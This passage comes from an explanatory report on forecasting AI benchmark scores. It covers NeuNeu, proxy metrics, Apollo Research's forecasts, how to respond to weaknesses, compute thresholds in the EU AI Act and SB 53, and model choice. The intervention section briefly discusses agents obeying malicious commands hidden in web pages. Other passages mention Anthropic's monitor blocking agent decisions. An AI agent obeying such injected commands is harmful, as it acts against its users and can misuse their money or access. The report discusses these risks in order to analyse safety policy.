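*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu. Three members of the team had also produced the 39% finding. The team trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. From the first 20% of a new run, it predicts scores for the remaining 80%. Its inputs are the scores so far and the language model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

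The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy. The S-shaped curve did worse even though the team gave it the true future loss. The table shows the average error in percentage points on some of the tasks, with a simple guess for comparison.

| Task | Guessing the average past score | S-shaped curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
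| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

NeuNeu was much better on HellaSwag, but on BoolQ it barely improved on a guess. It also worked on tasks left out of its training and on a 7-billion-parameter model that was not a pure Transformer. The ranges it gave to cover 80% of outcomes covered 77.6%. Given the first fifth of two runs, it picked the one with the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

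The comparison still favors NeuNeu because it uses the new run's own early scores, while the S-shaped curve is fitted to other runs and isn't adjusted to this one. Hu and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of the improvement to a version that used only past scores, and the remaining 10% to the token probabilities. A simpler curve, shifted to fit the early scores, might therefore recover some of the gain. NeuNeu's forecasting problem is also easier than the two-stage method's. It predicts the performance of a model that is already in training, over at most a fivefold increase in computation, and only on classification tasks.

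On very hard tasks, early scores may all be close to zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looks for progress in a model's next-token predictions as it reads a correct solution. A model that can't finish a proof may still give a high probability to each step once it has seen the steps before it. The team had models read expert solutions and recorded, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five choices. Weighting the tokens in different ways gave 80 measures, which a simple formula combined into one score.

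They tested 18 reasoning models on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They set the formula's weights using four benchmarks, then used the formula to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web pages. Loss was a weak baseline here because the models came from different families and had different post-training. The 0.81 may also be slightly too high, because each test ranked all 18 models, including the 60% whose scores on the other benchmarks helped set the weights.

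In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints to predict accuracy after up to 18 times as much computation. Predictions based on their measures had roughly half the error of the alternatives. The method needs worked solutions, but these can come from other AI models, and a few can be wrong. For most users, it is mainly useful for ranking models, though a rank doesn't show what share of the problems a model will solve.

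### Does one gain predict the next?

A much simpler forecast would assume that tasks that have improved quickly will keep improving quickly. Alyssa Vance's *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with published scores. For each task, Vance compared the gain from a small Gopher model to the 7-billion-parameter one with the gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter one. The correlation was close to zero for both BIG-bench tasks and MMLU subjects. With three PaLM models, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second.

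Several commenters blamed noise. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance can move a score by up to about 5 points. Vance answered that noise should make the correlation between the two gains negative, because if the middle model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small.

Noise and real differences between tasks can cancel, however. Suppose each task improves at its own steady pace, that these paces have a standard deviation of τ, and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between successive gains is

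(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is −0.5 if all tasks really improve at the same pace, zero if τ equals σ, and 0.5 if τ is twice σ. A correlation of zero is therefore compatible with some tasks consistently improving faster than others. Vance considered this but doubted that the two effects would cancel in so many comparisons.

Other replies cited floor and ceiling effects. The smaller models were near chance on MMLU, so their gains contained little information. Ceilings mattered less, since few scores were above 90% and switching to log-odds left the correlation near zero. The most convincing explanation is that performance on each task follows an S-shaped curve, which starts to climb at different scales for different tasks. Going from 7 to 280 billion parameters is a 40-fold increase, enough for a task to begin and finish most of its climb in one step. Scores can therefore be flat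 before a large gain or level off after one.

The post is good evidence against extrapolating a task's latest gain, but weaker evidence against fitting curves, because each comparison used only three or four widely spaced models, with a single run at each size. A developer with many closely spaced models can see where a task lies on its curve.

### Judging difficulty from the task itself

A new task may have no scores. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to estimate a task's difficulty from its description, before any agent attempts it. Their data covered 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for AI agents. They calculated each task's true difficulty from the successes and failures of 497 agents, using item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

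The predictor used the length and structure of the task description, a numerical summary of a plan that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the task, and the uncertainty of several open-weight models as they read the plan. Its difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.399 with the true ranking when it had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on a benchmark it had not seen. If both rankings come from roughly bell-shaped scores, the predictor would pick the harder of two tasks about 64% of the time on a familiar benchmark and 58% on a new one, compared with 50% by chance.

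Krsteski and Meyer also show that such predictions can look much better under a different measure, AUC, which here is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one. A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still has an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The estimates need about 25 times fewer tokens than ten trial runs per task, so they could help a benchmark's designers decide which tasks to try first, but they are too weak to forecast a score.

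### Apollo Research's forecasts against the results

All of these tests used results that already existed or came from a developer's own models. In February 2025, the AI safety lab Apollo Research published forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for models that other companies had not yet released. The team had no figures for these models' training computation, so they started from release dates. They fitted a straight line to the best Chatbot Arena rating at each date, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. Chatbot Arena ratings are based on users' choices between two models' replies.

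In tests on past data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. Some of those tests covered forecasts only two months ahead. The team made one forecast for agents in a simple software setup and another for agents in the best published setup. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best one.

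Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition tasks. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Apollo, simple setup | Apollo, best setup | Survey median | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
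| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Apollo's forecast for the best setup was 6 points too high on SWE-Bench and 16 points too low on Cybench. The best scores can't be used to judge the forecasts for the simple setup, including the only RE-Bench forecast, although the gap there is large. The RE-Bench result also covers only five of the seven tasks.

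Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents would reach 90% on SWE-Bench around March 2026. According to the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The forecast date was nearly right, but progress came in one jump, while the method assumes a steady rise.

The other two dates were too late. The central forecast for expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, about a year after a model scored 1.13, though that result was inside the 95% interval, which spanned almost eight years. The central forecast for 90% on Cybench was also December 2026, and the interval began in April. Opus 4.6, released in February, solved all the tasks in the 35-task subset that Anthropic uses. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, so Opus 4.6 would need to solve only one of the other five to reach 90%.

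The team had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models. This omission probably explains part of the error on Cybench and RE-Bench, but SWE-Bench scores did not exceed the forecast in 2025 even with reasoning models. Three benchmarks, all related to programming, are too few to estimate the method's error rate reliably.

### What a forecaster can state

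For a familiar benchmark, a forecaster can state a score and a range. If a developer keeps its training recipe and current models score clearly above chance, a realistic error is two or three points when predicting the average score over many tasks after a tenfold increase in computation. Single tasks need a wider range, perhaps 5 to 10 points. An outsider predicting the best score any company will reach in a year should allow for errors of 15 to 20 points, since training methods may also change.

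To forecast performance on a new benchmark, a forecaster first has to run existing models on it. Once several models score above chance, a benchmark index can give a first estimate of other models' scores, and with enough results the forecaster can fit a curve. If every score is near zero, repeated attempts or expert solutions may show which models are closest to succeeding. The forecaster can then rank models and say that scores will probably rise, but has little basis for predicting when. Capability boundaries don't help yet, because fitting one requires scores from many models.

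When nobody has tested an ability, forecasters have no curve to extend and must rely on judgment to estimate probabilities. In the survey, for example, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. A single event can't show whether 30% was a good estimate.

Even a first test may only put an upper limit on the current model's success rate. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the task has many steps and any mistake ruins the result, a modest improvement at each step can raise that rate sharply, as with the 20-token answers in an earlier section. To predict that increase, a forecaster would have to measure the steps separately.

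## What does uneven scaling mean for where to intervene?

Forecasts help people decide what to do about a model's weaknesses. A developer can wait for a larger model, change the training data or objective, add a tool, or restrict how people use the model. Safety researchers have to choose which problems to work on, and regulators which models need attention.

### Four responses to a weakness

| Response | Evidence in its favor | Example |
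|---|---|---|
| Wait for scale | Scores rise steadily with scale, and the delay does little harm | General exam knowledge |
| Change the data or objective | Small and large models do about equally badly, and targeted training helps | Reading analog clocks |
| Add a tool | The model lacks information that a tool can supply | Obscure facts |
| Restrict use | Rare failures do serious harm, and no fix is reliable enough yet | Agents that read untrusted web pages |

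Suppose a developer wants to gain 16 percentage points on a test of obscure facts and on a test of reading clocks. In Li's tests, ten times the parameters added about 16 points on obscure facts, so a model ten times larger should achieve the first gain. But training that model compute-optimally takes about 100 times the computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.3 years.

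On clocks, a Qwen model with nearly 60 times as many parameters as the small model scored only 0.3 points higher, which could be chance. Even if the gain is real, closing a 16-point gap at that rate would take more than 90 tenfold increases in size. Targeted training of the small model added 32 points, so waiting for larger models makes no sense here. Waiting could work for obscure facts, but a search tool can already supply many of them.

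Where to intervene also depends on the cost of the next model. Willison (2026) presents the view that, before Claude Fable, it felt silly to spend much time improving the software around a coding model, because the next model would cost the same or less and hide most of the problems. Fable's higher price weakens that argument.

Restricting use is often the quickest response. An agent that resists 99% of the malicious commands hidden in web pages will still obey about ten of every 1,000 it encounters. Its developer can let it read web pages but not send money until a more robust version is ready.

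### Should safety research go where scale doesn't help?

Developers have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, so a safety property that improves along with general ability will probably improve even if safety researchers ignore it. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, therefore argues that safety research should focus on properties that do not simply follow capability. Limited resources are another reason for this focus. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own conservative estimate, safety took about 6% of the company's computation for AI research and development in one week of July 2026.

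Suppose a project could add 10 points to either of two safety scores. The first is already rising by 15 points a year as models grow, so the project brings that progress forward by only eight months. The second is flat, so the gain lasts until someone else finds a fix.

One objection is that correlations can change direction, as happened on TruthfulQA between 2021 and 2024. A positive correlation may also exist partly because developers worked to improve the property. If they stopped because the property seemed to improve by itself, the improvement could stop too.

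A property can also improve too slowly to offset growing use. Heim and Koessler note that more capable models are more accurate and robust, which lowers the risk of failure, but people also use them more widely and rely on them more. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. According to Business Today, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions the company's research and engineering agents made in August 2026, or over 21,000 decisions. If a better model halved that rate but agents made four times as many decisions, the number of blocked decisions would double.

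Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining.

Finally, work on a property that follows capability can still be valuable. Eight months matter if people are harmed in that time. Scale may also provide an ability without the system that uses it. For example, a larger model may be better at monitoring other models, but someone still has to build and test the monitoring system.

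These objections are good reasons not to use a correlation as a funding cutoff. The argument still holds as a default, so a researcher who wants to work on something that scale is already improving should explain why the gain is needed sooner.

### What the legal thresholds count

Regulators can't test every model thoroughly, so some laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, use training computation to decide which models face extra duties. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). A July amendment postponed other parts of the Act but left these rules in place (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

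The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 51*, Heim and Koessler's account of the EU duties, and the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOPs | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Work meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
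| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents |
| Extra duties for large companies | None based on revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

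One way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed for 95 days, they performed about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs in total, which is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's.

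Reinforcement learning makes training computation harder to count. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, follows the EU guidelines and counts 32 extra chips that ran a grading model throughout each reinforcement learning stage. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much computation. That reason is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily, and both laws sensibly include post-training.

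### Does computation track risk?

Both laws assume that models trained with more computation usually pose more risk. Heim and Koessler divide this assumption into three links: more computation lowers the loss, lower loss goes with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities go with more risk. None of the links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and each stage depended only on the one before, the correlation between computation and risk would be 0.8³, about 0.51. Uneven scaling weakens the link between loss and capabilities. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself.

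Anthropic's figures seriously test the assumption. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many took far less. One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* reports that Anthropic said in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model either.

If Kaplan counts computation as SB 53 does, most of the 2026 models are not "frontier models" under that law. Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them, and the law would encourage but not require it to report critical safety incidents involving them. Anthropic would still have the full duties for any Claude model above the threshold. The reported statement doesn't identify which models fall below it, so the most capable ones may be covered.

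SB 53 states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic's case is different because it is a leading company that can apparently build strong models below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition so that it covers models at the frontier.

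Training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws largely assume models become more capable through pretraining, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold rules it surveys imposes duties based on the computation used while answering. It also lists ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or using more computation for each answer.

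Still, training computation has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas capability tests need at least a partly trained model and user numbers exist only after release. A rule that requires developers to protect a model from theft during training needs a measure that is available early. Heim and Koessler add that using less computation to stay below a threshold usually makes the model weaker, which discourages evasion, and that high costs keep most small developers below the threshold. They estimate that the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run cost about $70 million.

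They also argue that cloud companies could verify computation without seeing a developer's secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, in practice, the EU, US and UK rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group at the governor's request, concludes that regulators should not rely on training computation alone, though it may work best as a cheap first filter. Heim and Koessler likewise want more precise tests to determine which safety measures a model ultimately needs.

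Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 are dangerous. A threshold selects 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. Regulators can then examine 50 models closely instead of 1,000, but they will miss two dangerous ones unless the law offers another way to reach them.

The EU can designate individual models that fall below its threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that such models may pose systemic risk, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software built around them. California's SB 53 grants no comparable power and sets a threshold ten times as high, so Anthropic's figures are a stronger objection to it than to the EU's rule.

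California may move toward direct testing. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for independent safety tests throughout training, development and deployment, and for giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026).

### Testing for dangerous abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), an early case for caution, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic observed that a model's loss falls predictably with scale while its specific abilities are hard to predict. The predictable improvement in loss encourages companies to build larger models, even though the models' unpredictable abilities make the consequences difficult to foresee.

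Four years later, the problem remains, and Pachocki says OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear.

A developer needs a separate test for each dangerous ability it can identify, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A model that looks safe on one test may still be dangerous in another way, and a sudden gain in one of these abilities may not show up in a general index of capability.

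The spacing of the tests also affects how much warning a developer gets. On the third section's example curve with a bend at 10^22 FLOPs, accuracy rises from 28% to 62% as computation increases tenfold. A developer who tests only at those two points sees one large jump. Testing after each doubling gives 28%, 39%, 51% and 60%, which leaves time to add safeguards as accuracy rises.

Scale shouldn't be the only trigger for intervention, since post-training can add abilities to a model without changing its size. Heim and Koessler recommend fine-tuning and otherwise enhancing a model during evaluation to bring out as much of its ability as possible. They would repeat the tests periodically and for each new model family, but not for every minor variant. Some tests must happen before release, because a company's own staff and agents may already be using the model.

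None of this covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Outside experts can find some of them through open-ended testing, and incident reports can reveal others after release.

### Choosing a model for a task

Larger models are usually better, so the largest affordable one is a reasonable first candidate. But exceptions are common enough that users should compare it with a smaller model on their own work before choosing. The results can surprise even developers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

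The newest model isn't always the most useful one either. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, and Astra might suit another user's tasks better.

Price also matters. Willison cites spending data from Ramp, which provides business credit cards, in which Opus 4.8 had a 28.0% share in July 2026 and the more expensive Fable 5 had 8.0%. These data don't measure which model did better work.

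A fair comparison uses the same tasks, tools and instructions for both models. Suppose the small model succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and the large one on 85, with 7 tasks solved only by the small model and 12 only by the large one. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this big would arise by chance about 36% of the time, so the user needs more tasks to tell whether one is better.

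If a larger test confirms the five-point gap, the choice between the models depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the small model costs $0.10 per task and the large one $0.50. Over 20 tasks, the large model costs $8 more and prevents one failure on average, so it saves money only if fixing a failure costs more than $8. With failure rates of 20% for the small model and 15% for the large one, a $5 failure brings the average total cost per task to $1.10 with the small model and $1.25 with the large one. At $20 per failure, the totals are $4.10 and $3.50.
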